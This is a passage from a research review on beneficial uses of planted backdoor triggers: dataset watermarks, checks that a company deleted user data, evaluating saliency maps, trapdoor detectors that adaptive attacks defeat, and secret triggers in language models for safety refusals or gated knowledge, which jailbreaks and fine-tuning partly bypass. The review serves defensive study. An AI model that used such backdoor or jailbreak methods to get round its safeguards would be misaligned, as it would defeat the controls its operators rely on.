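Marking data is harder when it has no labels, because the owner can't attach wrong ones. In contrastive learning, a network called an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for two random crops of the same image similar. The data's owner doesn't control this training. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, tested six published backdoor attacks on such encoders as dataset watermarks. They trained encoders with four contrastive methods on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images altered. Two of the attacks never did better than chance, because they assume the target class is absent from the training data.

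The other four were SSL-Backdoor, which pastes a small coloured patch on images; CTRL, which adds a faint frequency pattern; BLTO, which optimises a faint pattern against a simulated training run; and Noisy Alignment, which joins a triggered image to an ordinary image of the target class. A weak backdoor can still work as a mark if it pulls the outputs for triggered images closer together. Dai and colleagues therefore computed the average cosine similarity among the encoder's outputs for triggered images and subtracted the same average for clean images. The table gives this difference multiplied by 100. Each range covers the four training methods, and "highest elsewhere" is the largest value for any encoder trained on one of three other datasets.

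| Mark | Marked CIFAR-10 | Highest elsewhere | Marked ImageNet-100 | Highest elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | 5.4 to 15.7 | 5.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 |
| CTRL | 0.7 to 31.5 | 1.1 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.5 |
| BLTO | 7.4 to 13.2 | 4.4 | 11.0 to 23.9 | 11.9 |
| Noisy Alignment | 13.6 to 55.8 | 10.3 | 14.4 to 59.9 | 4.7 |

SSL-Backdoor and CTRL fail on ImageNet-100, where the images are larger and a patch of fixed size covers much less of each one. CTRL also fails on CIFAR-10 for one of the four training methods. BLTO separates marked from unmarked encoders within each training method, but an owner seldom knows which method a suspect used, and across methods the two groups' scores overlap slightly on ImageNet-100. An encoder that never saw the marked images can score 11.9, so treating any positive difference as proof would lead owners to accuse innocent developers.

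Only Noisy Alignment separates the groups cleanly on both datasets, but it's also the easiest mark to filter out. On a standard measure of visual similarity, where 1 means identical to the original, its altered images score 0.12 on CIFAR-10 and 0.22 on ImageNet-100, while CTRL's score above 0.95 on both. A curator looking through the data would probably notice Noisy Alignment's joined images.

Further training also matters, because people usually add a classifier to an encoder and train it on labelled images. On ImageNet-100, the Noisy Alignment signal remained strong when the classifier output its probabilities (19 to 85 on the same scale), but fell to 1 or less when it output only the most likely class. These classifiers worked on the same kind of image as the encoder's training data, so a different task would be a harder test.

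### Has the company deleted the data?

Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their data erased, but deleting the files doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. Machine unlearning removes the data's influence on the model, most simply by retraining without the data. People who request erasure have no direct way to see whether a company has unlearned their data.

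Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, let users check whether a company has deleted their data from its model. Before uploading images, a user picks four random pixels as a private trigger and a random target label, then adds the trigger to some of the images and gives those images the target label. Once the company has trained its model, the user confirms that the trigger works. The user then requests deletion, gives the company time to act, and submits images with the trigger again to see whether it still works.

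Two success rates determine how well the test works. Let $p$ be the probability that the model returns the target label if the company kept the data, and $q$ the probability if it deleted the data. The user can estimate $p$ before requesting deletion, and $q$ by trying a fresh trigger that the model has never seen. Suppose $q = 0.1$, $p = 0.95$, and the user sends 10 queries and raises the alarm at 5 or more hits. The chance of accusing an honest company is

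$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{10-k} \approx 0.0016,$$

or about 0.16%. A company that kept the data escapes if there are at most 4 hits, which happens about 3 times in a million.

Sommer and colleagues tested this on four image datasets and one dataset of news articles. In each, 5% of users marked half of their data. The company either trained normally or used Neural Cleanse, a defense that searches for the smallest pattern that flips images to a given label, then retrains the model to ignore it. The last two columns give the chance of failing to detect undeleted data with 30 queries and a false alarm rate of at most 0.1%.

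| Dataset | $p$ / $q$, no defense | $p$ / $q$, with defense | Misses, no defense | Misses, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwriting) | 95.6% / 11.0% | 66.6% / 10.5% | $3.2 \times 10^{-22}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| FEMNIST (handwriting, by writer) | 100.0% / 8.5% | 71.0% / 10.3% | $2.2 \times 10^{-77}$ | $4.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.7% / 7.8% | 75.9% / 11.0% | $4.1 \times 10^{-24}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
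| ImageNet | 93.9% / 0.1% | 85.2% / 0.1% | $2.0 \times 10^{-34}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-23}$ |
| AG News | 95.6% / 26.5% | not applicable | $6.6 \times 10^{-12}$ | not applicable |

The defense weakens the triggers without removing them, so users can compensate by making more queries. At the EMNIST rate of 66.6%, the 10-query test above would miss about 8% of companies that kept the data, but with 30 queries a miss is very unlikely.

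The tiny probabilities are based on averages over all users, but individual users differ. When Sommer and colleagues took this variation into account, a single user would wrongly clear a company that had kept the data 2.1% of the time on EMNIST, 3.8% on CIFAR-10 and 8.1% on AG News. Pooling the results of three users reduced this to 0.04% on AG News and below 0.001% on the other two datasets. A few users would also accuse an honest company, because their triggers worked on models that had never seen their data. This probably happened when someone else had chosen a similar trigger and the same label.

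The user must be able to alter the data before uploading it and needs at least a few dozen examples. They must also query the model anonymously, because a company that recognised them could answer from a special model that excludes only their data. If the company keeps training on new data, the trigger may fade by itself, so the user should run the test soon after requesting deletion.

### How a dishonest company can pass

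Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, describe a company that retrains without the user's data but chooses the remaining examples to imitate it. Whenever the original training would have used a deleted example $(x_u, y_u)$, the company substitutes the most similar remaining example with the same label:

$$\mathcal{N}(x_u, y_u) = \underset{(x,y)\,\in\, D\setminus D_u,\; y = y_u}{\arg\min} \|x - x_u\|,$$

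where $D$ is the full dataset and $D_u$ the deleted part. The substitutes push the weights in nearly the same direction as the deleted examples would have. But they don't contain the private trigger, so the user's test finds nothing. The company can even publish a log of every training step, and an auditor who reruns it will find that no deleted example was used.

This is a narrower form of cheating than keeping the old model, since the company has to do a full retraining. Zhang and colleagues also have a method that takes less computation and forges the log from the original training, but it deceives only some audits of the log and doesn't pass the trigger test. The trigger test therefore still catches a company that just keeps the old model.

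The test has a larger gap when the company uses approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights to resemble those of a retrained model and takes much less computation than retraining. Sommer and colleagues suggested using their triggers to measure how well such methods work. However, a trigger is an unusually distinct pattern, and an adjustment could break its link to the target label without removing the influence of the user's ordinary photographs. In their experiments, half of each user's data carried no trigger, and the test provides no direct evidence about that half. This matters less with full retraining, because a company that leaves out a user's marked images will normally leave out the rest of that user's files too.

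Other tests could examine the unmarked data, but the same model can pass one unlearning test and fail another, as Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods. They warn that a company could publish only the results that favour it.

### Scoring explanations against a known cause

Many explanation methods for image classifiers produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to the decision. These maps are hard to check because nobody knows which pixels the network used. A map may look sensible to a person only because it highlights what that person would have looked at. When a trigger causes a backdoored network's decision, a good map should highlight the trigger.

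*What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) tested seven methods this way. Backpropagation, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and a combination of the last two use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The other three change parts of the image and watch the output. Occlusion slides a blank window across the image, feature ablation alters groups of pixels, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies. Lin and colleagues planted triggers of various sizes, colours, shapes and textures in 36 networks trained on ImageNet, and produced maps for 100 test images.

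They scored each map mainly by intersection over union and recovery rate. Intersection over union is the area shared by the highlighted box and the trigger, divided by the total area the two cover, so 1 is a perfect match. For the recovery rate, they replaced the highlighted pixels with those of the original photograph and counted how often the network returned to the correct label. They also measured how many altered pixels remained after this repair and how long each method took.

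No method always had the best overlap with the trigger. LIME had the highest recovery rate on 8 of the 18 networks with a single target label and on 14 of the 18 with several. Guided Grad-CAM, the combined method, overlapped the trigger 73% better than Grad-CAM on average. Lin and colleagues concluded that only LIME could uncover the whole trigger. Their figures are less favourable, since LIME's average overlap ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 depending on the network and trigger.

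Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, found that much of Lin and colleagues' ranking came from the scoring procedure. Lin and colleagues had ignored the sign of the gradients for some methods but not others, and used a fixed brightness threshold to decide what counted as highlighted. They had also drawn one box around everything highlighted, so a single stray pixel could enlarge it greatly. Ya and colleagues instead took as many of the brightest pixels from each map as the trigger contained, and compared those directly with the trigger. With a square trigger in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, LIME's overlap rose from 0.002 to 0.979, and its average rank among the seven methods went from 6.25 to 1.00. Rankings that can reverse like this are of little use unless the scoring rules are settled first. *Backdoor-based Explainable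 AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024) adds that results depend on how researchers process the maps and which of the network's outputs they ask the method to explain.

A more basic problem is that the planted trigger, used as the known answer, may not be exactly what the network learned. Ya and colleagues searched for other patterns that activate the same backdoors and found many, some far from the planted trigger and more effective than it. When they repeated the scoring on CIFAR-10 with three of these patterns, LIME's overlap was between 0.07 and 0.31, compared with at least 0.96 for the planted triggers. The network may also rely on only part of the trigger. Lin and colleagues had seen signs of this, since a few leftover trigger pixels were sometimes enough to keep the wrong label. A map that highlights only the corner of a square trigger might then be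 right but would still get a lower score. Ya and colleagues tie the backdoor more closely to the planted pattern by searching for the strongest alternative trigger at each training step and training the network not to respond to it.

Even with a perfect trigger, an explanation method that finds planted causes may not find natural ones. A trigger is a compact patch that decides the outcome alone, whereas a network may recognise a harvester from its shape, its colour and the field around it, with no single part being necessary. In one example from Lin and colleagues, a method's map correctly highlighted a harvester in the plain photograph, but when they added a yellow square that made the network answer "tench", a kind of fish, the map highlighted the hay. So a method can do well on a natural cause and badly on a planted one, and the reverse seems just as possible. Jia and colleagues also found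 a difference inside networks, where ordinary triggers activate different and fewer neurons than real images of the target class do. Failing to find an obvious patch is a good reason to distrust a method, provided the network uses the whole patch, but finding it is much weaker evidence that the method would find a cause that nobody planted.

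## Can planted triggers defend a model in use?

Ownership tests, deletion checks and scored explanations all examine a trained model. Planted triggers can also be used while a model is serving users, as bait for attackers or as a switch that changes a language model's behavior.

### Bait for adversarial examples

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example as an image that an attacker has altered so that the model's answer changes but a person's does not, while the image stays within a set distance of the original. Ordinary networks are vulnerable to such images even though nobody planted the weakness. To make one, an attacker typically picks a target label and changes the image in small steps, each of which raises the probability the model assigns to that label.

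In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) left a network's natural weak spots in place and added larger ones. These trapdoors are backdoors that the model's owner plants as bait. The trigger should be an easier route to the target label than any natural weakness, so an attacker's search should end at an image that affects the network much as the trigger does. The owner knows what that effect looks like and can watch for it. The defense has three steps.

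1. *Plant a trapdoor for each protected label.* The owner draws a faint pattern $\Delta_t$ for each label $y_t$. When Shan and colleagues protected every label, each pattern was five small squares of random noise, blended into the image at 10% strength. The owner then trains the model $F_\theta$ to minimise

$$\ell(y, F_\theta(x)) + \lambda \sum_{y_t \neq y} \ell(y_t, F_\theta(x + \Delta_t)),$$

where $y$ is the true label of image $x$, the loss $\ell$ measures how far an output is from the desired label, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the trapdoors. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary images. The second teaches it to answer $y_t$ whenever $\Delta_t$ is present.

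2. *Record a signature.* Let $g(x)$ be the list of activations just before the network's final output. The signature of a trapdoor is the average of $g(x + \Delta_t)$ over many images.

3. *Check each input.* When the model assigns an input to $y_t$, the owner computes the cosine similarity between the input's activations and the signature for $y_t$, which is 1 when the two lists are proportional. The owner flags the input if the similarity passes a threshold, set so that only a chosen share of ordinary images, such as 5%, would pass it.

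### What the theorem leaves open

Suppose a trapdoor works on any input with probability at least $1 - \mu$. Shan and colleagues prove that if an attacker's image has nearly the same activations as an image with the trapdoor, it also gets the target label with probability at least $1 - \mu$. If the attacker's images come from a different distribution than the owner's, the bound falls to $1 - (\mu + \rho)$, where $\rho$ is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions.

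The theorem therefore shows that images succeed as attacks if their activations inside the network resemble the trapdoor's. The defense depends on the converse, that successful attacks resemble the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues state that they haven't proved this and rely on experiments instead. There is little reason to expect it to hold for every attack, since planting an easy way to produce a label doesn't remove the harder ways.

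### Detection of standard attacks

Shan and colleagues ran six published attacks on each of their models, which classified handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 images and the faces of 1,283 people from YouTube videos. Without the similarity check, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, about as often as against ordinary models. The trapdoors don't make a model harder to fool, so all the protection comes from detecting attacks.

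When trapdoors protected every label, the check caught at least 94.0% of the adversarial inputs from each attack on each dataset, at a false positive rate of 5%. At a false positive rate of 2%, it caught at least 88.3%. The trapdoors reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1.04% and increased training time by up to half.

Shan and colleagues also ran three earlier detectors on the same attacks. Feature squeezing compares the model's outputs for an image and a smoothed copy, MagNet uses extra networks to flag or repair suspicious images, and LID measures a geometric property of the activations. The table gives each detector's result against the attack it handled worst. The false positive rates were 5%, except for MagNet's, which ranged from 4.7% to 7.9%.

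| Dataset | Trapdoors | Feature squeezing | MagNet | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94% | 94% | 83% | 86% |
| Traffic signs | 96% | 45% | 89% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94% | 33% | 82% | 79% |
| YouTube faces | 95% | 59% | 89% | 72% |

Trapdoors were the most consistent of the four, but their 5% false positive rate is high for a busy service, since they would flag 50,000 of every million ordinary images.

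Removing the trapdoors didn't help the attacker either. Shan and colleagues erased them from a copy of the model and used that copy to find adversarial examples, which fooled the deployed model at most 6.7% of the time. Examples from a model trained without trapdoors fooled it at most 3.0% of the time. A trapdoor only has to stay in the owner's model, because that is the one the attacker needs to fool, so it doesn't have to survive in a thief's copy as an ownership mark does.

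### The adaptive attack

None of the six attacks was designed to evade the detector. An adaptive attack is a harder test because the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defense. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, searched for images that would fool the classifier without being flagged by the detector, keeping to the original limit on how much each pixel could change. The detection rate fell to 0% at a false positive rate of 10%.

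The AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell to 0.02. It is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The detector therefore scored the adversarial image as less suspicious in almost all such pairs. The attack also broke the defense when the attacker didn't know the signature, so keeping the signature secret is not enough.

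A defense that withstands its designers' own adaptive attack may still fail against someone else's. Shan and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack on their defense, and it failed. Carlini's first attempt with the same basic formula reduced the detection AUC to 0.46, and he couldn't explain why theirs hadn't worked. Breaking the defense took him two and a half hours from his first look at the code.

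Shan and colleagues included Carlini's attacks in the final version of their paper, along with a possible countermeasure. The detector compares only a random sample of neurons with the signature, and the owner can change the sample at any time. On MNIST, using 5% of the neurons cut the attack's success rate from nearly 90% to about 40%. Planting several trapdoors per label added little protection when the attacker knew the signatures. Shan and colleagues call these results preliminary, and a 40% success rate is still a serious weakness. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker who makes five has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, although the failures may raise an alarm.

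Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) later attacked a version that, by their description, included the random sampling. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, they reported 100% success on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false positive rate. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the images evaded their detector. Trapdoors of this design can catch an attacker who uses standard tools without suspecting a trap, but they don't stop one who knows about the defense.

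### Trapdoors against stolen data and stolen models

Model inversion attacks the privacy of training data. For example, an attacker who has the weights of a face recognition model searches for images that the model confidently assigns to one person, hoping to recover that person's appearance. In *Trap-MID*, Liu and Chen (2024) planted a trapdoor for each person so that the search would find a trigger on a stranger's face instead. These attacks favour natural-looking images, so Liu and Chen also trained the triggers to be hard to tell from ordinary photographs. Their theorem shows that more effective and more natural triggers are more likely to mislead an attack, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular attack will be misled.

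In a test on a model that recognises 1,000 celebrities, a separate classifier judged whether the reconstructed faces resembled the right people. For the strongest attack, the classifier recognised the target in 95.8% of reconstructions from the undefended model and 6.2% of those from the defended one. The defense lowered the model's own accuracy from 86.2% to 81.4%.

Two other attacks first trained copies of the model on its outputs and still succeeded 41.6% and 61.3% of the time, down from 67.6% and 79.5%. A copy trained on the model's outputs for ordinary images tends to lose both trapdoors and ownership marks, because none of those images contains the trigger.

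Liu and Chen then designed an adaptive attack for someone who knows the trapdoor signatures. They used a classifier's internal features to measure how far each reconstruction lay from the nearest real photograph. The defense raised the average distance from 1,174 to 2,056, but the adaptive attack reduced it to 1,400. This undid about three quarters of the increase, though results varied widely between runs. On this measure, the best earlier defense reached 1,412 against the ordinary attack, although Liu and Chen write that their defense still beats earlier ones. The adaptive attack did worse, with a distance of 1,790, when the attacker had to work from a different collection of faces.

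In *HoneypotNet*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) aimed to plant a backdoor in the copy that a thief makes by training on a model's answers, even though the thief sends the model only clean images. The owner replaces the model's last layer and adjusts the new one in repeated rounds. In each round, the owner trains a small stand-in for the thief's copy on the layer's outputs and searches for a patch that makes the stand-in choose a target class. The owner then adjusts the layer to respond to that patch while still classifying ordinary images correctly. The copy picks up the backdoor by training on the probabilities that the layer returns.

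In tests of HoneypotNet across five copying methods and four datasets, with 30,000 queries each, the copies chose the target class for 57% to 92% of images carrying the patch. When the thief used a different network design from the owner's, the lowest rate was 52%. An ordinary backdoor mark, the dataset watermark of Yiming Li and colleagues, barely transferred to copies. On CIFAR-10, copies assigned fewer than 4% of triggered images from other classes to the watermark's target class, compared with 52% to 76% for HoneypotNet.

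The owner can use the patch to show that someone copied the model, or to make the copy fail on demand. But a customer allowed to train on the model's answers would get the same backdoor and pass it on to their users. Wang and colleagues tried one backdoor detector and one method that prunes suspicious neurons, and the backdoor withstood both. Neither was designed to counter HoneypotNet, so it is unknown whether the backdoor would withstand a thief who knew about the method.

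### A safety trigger and an access key

Some companies let customers fine-tune a language model through an online service. A customer can use harmful training examples to teach the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. In *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues proposed a defense known as BackdoorAlign, which Li and Kim call SafeTrigger. The provider mixes a few examples of safe replies, each preceded by a secret string, into the customer's data. When the model is in use, the provider silently puts the same string before every request, and the model again refuses harmful ones. The method depends on the provider controlling how the model runs.

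A planted trigger can serve as an access key that unlocks knowledge the model withholds by default. Liu and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as SudoLM. Li and Kim rebuilt it on Llama2-7B, with 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors as the restricted knowledge. Each question appeared twice in training, with a full answer when the key was present and a refusal when it was absent. They added the same number of unrestricted instructions. In a second version, the key protected facts about 20 of 200 fictional authors. In both versions, the restricted knowledge stays in the weights, and training only teaches the model when to reveal it.

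### Two positions on "positive backdoors"

Two papers from 2026 take opposite views of such methods. In *Backdoor4Good*, published in March, Li and colleagues present triggers as a reliable way to control a model. They trained four open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on four tasks: refusing harmful requests, adopting a style, unlocking medical answers and stating the model's identity. Each task used 200 examples with a trigger and 200 without. They placed the trigger in the system prompt, the instructions an operator puts before the user's message.

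Li and colleagues report that the intended behaviour appeared 97% of the time with the trigger and less than 2% of the time without it. (Their individual results with the trigger average 98.5%.) The lowest rate with the trigger was 82%, for medical access on Gemma-2-9B. For two of the models, 10 to 20 trigger examples were enough. Later fine-tuning on general instructions mostly preserved the triggers, but fine-tuning on code weakened some of them. When all four triggers were put into one model, two models kept them nearly intact, while Gemma's access trigger became much less reliable.

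In May, Li and Kim argued that researchers should stop using the label "positive backdoor" because it suggests that good intentions make the mechanism safe. They prefer the neutral term "Secret Alignment" and want people to presume that trigger-based protection is insecure until strict tests show otherwise. They accept that cryptography and system-level controls can give stronger guarantees, but expect people to use triggers anyway because they are cheap and easy to deploy.

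They propose six criteria. The table shows what each one requires and a result from their retests. "Harmful compliance" is the share of harmful requests that the model answered. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model break its rules.

| Criterion | Question | Safety trigger | Access key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Does the trigger produce the intended behaviour? | Harmful compliance fell from 94.9% to 5.5% | Handled 93.0% of medical-test questions correctly |
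| Harmlessness | Does the model keep its other abilities? | School mathematics score fell from 24.0 to 18.4 | General knowledge score fell from 41.8 to 36.5 |
| Persistence | Does the behaviour survive later training? | Harmful compliance rose to between 7.3% and 8.0% | Correct handling fell to between 71.5% and 86.0% |
| Efficiency | How much data and computing does it need? | 11 added examples | Thousands of examples |
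| Robustness | Does it withstand unusual inputs and adversaries? | Harmful compliance rose to 18.8% when a customer interfered | Bypass rose from 0.27% to 45.73% under jailbreaks |
| Reliability | Does it create or leave other risks in deployment? | Harmful compliance was 94.6% under a jailbreak | Only 42.5% of answers about restricted authors were correct |

In a stronger test of customer interference, harmful compliance reached 26.8%, still far below the level without the trigger, so the defense kept much of its value. BackdoorAlign's failure under a jailbreak is less surprising, because it was designed to counter harmful fine-tuning, not jailbreaks. The access key's failure is more serious, because its whole purpose is to keep out people without the key. The version with fictional authors did even worse. People without the key got restricted answers 66.9% of the time just by asking, and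 85.6% of the time with jailbreaks. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts gave 87.5% correct answers, about twice the access-key model's rate.

Li and Kim explain these differences by how broad the triggered behaviour is and how complicated a decision the model has to make. A fingerprint only requires the model to recall one fixed reply. That reply seldom overlaps with ordinary outputs, so later training is unlikely to overwrite it, and the fingerprint survived all their fine-tuning tests. A safety trigger has to change the answers to a whole class of requests, and an access key also requires the model to judge whether a question is restricted and whether the key is present. These broader behaviours overlap with ordinary answers, so they are more likely to damage those answers and to fade when the answers change.

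This is plausible, but three methods on closely related models are a small sample. The safety trigger and the access key are both broad, so the comparison can't separate the effect of breadth from that of complexity. The provider also added the safety trigger's examples again in each round of training, which helped it in the persistence test. A simple trigger isn't necessarily secure either, since prompts that merely resembled the real trigger often set off the fingerprint.

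The two papers' results conflict less than their positions do, because they largely test different things. Li and colleagues measured whether a trigger works when the operator uses it as intended, and whether it survives fine-tuning that isn't meant to remove it. They describe the triggers as resistant to tampering, but they did not test them against an adversary trying to disable or bypass them. Li and Kim included such adversaries. Their medical access key works almost perfectly when people without the key ask directly for restricted answers, but fails nearly half the time when they use a jailbreak.
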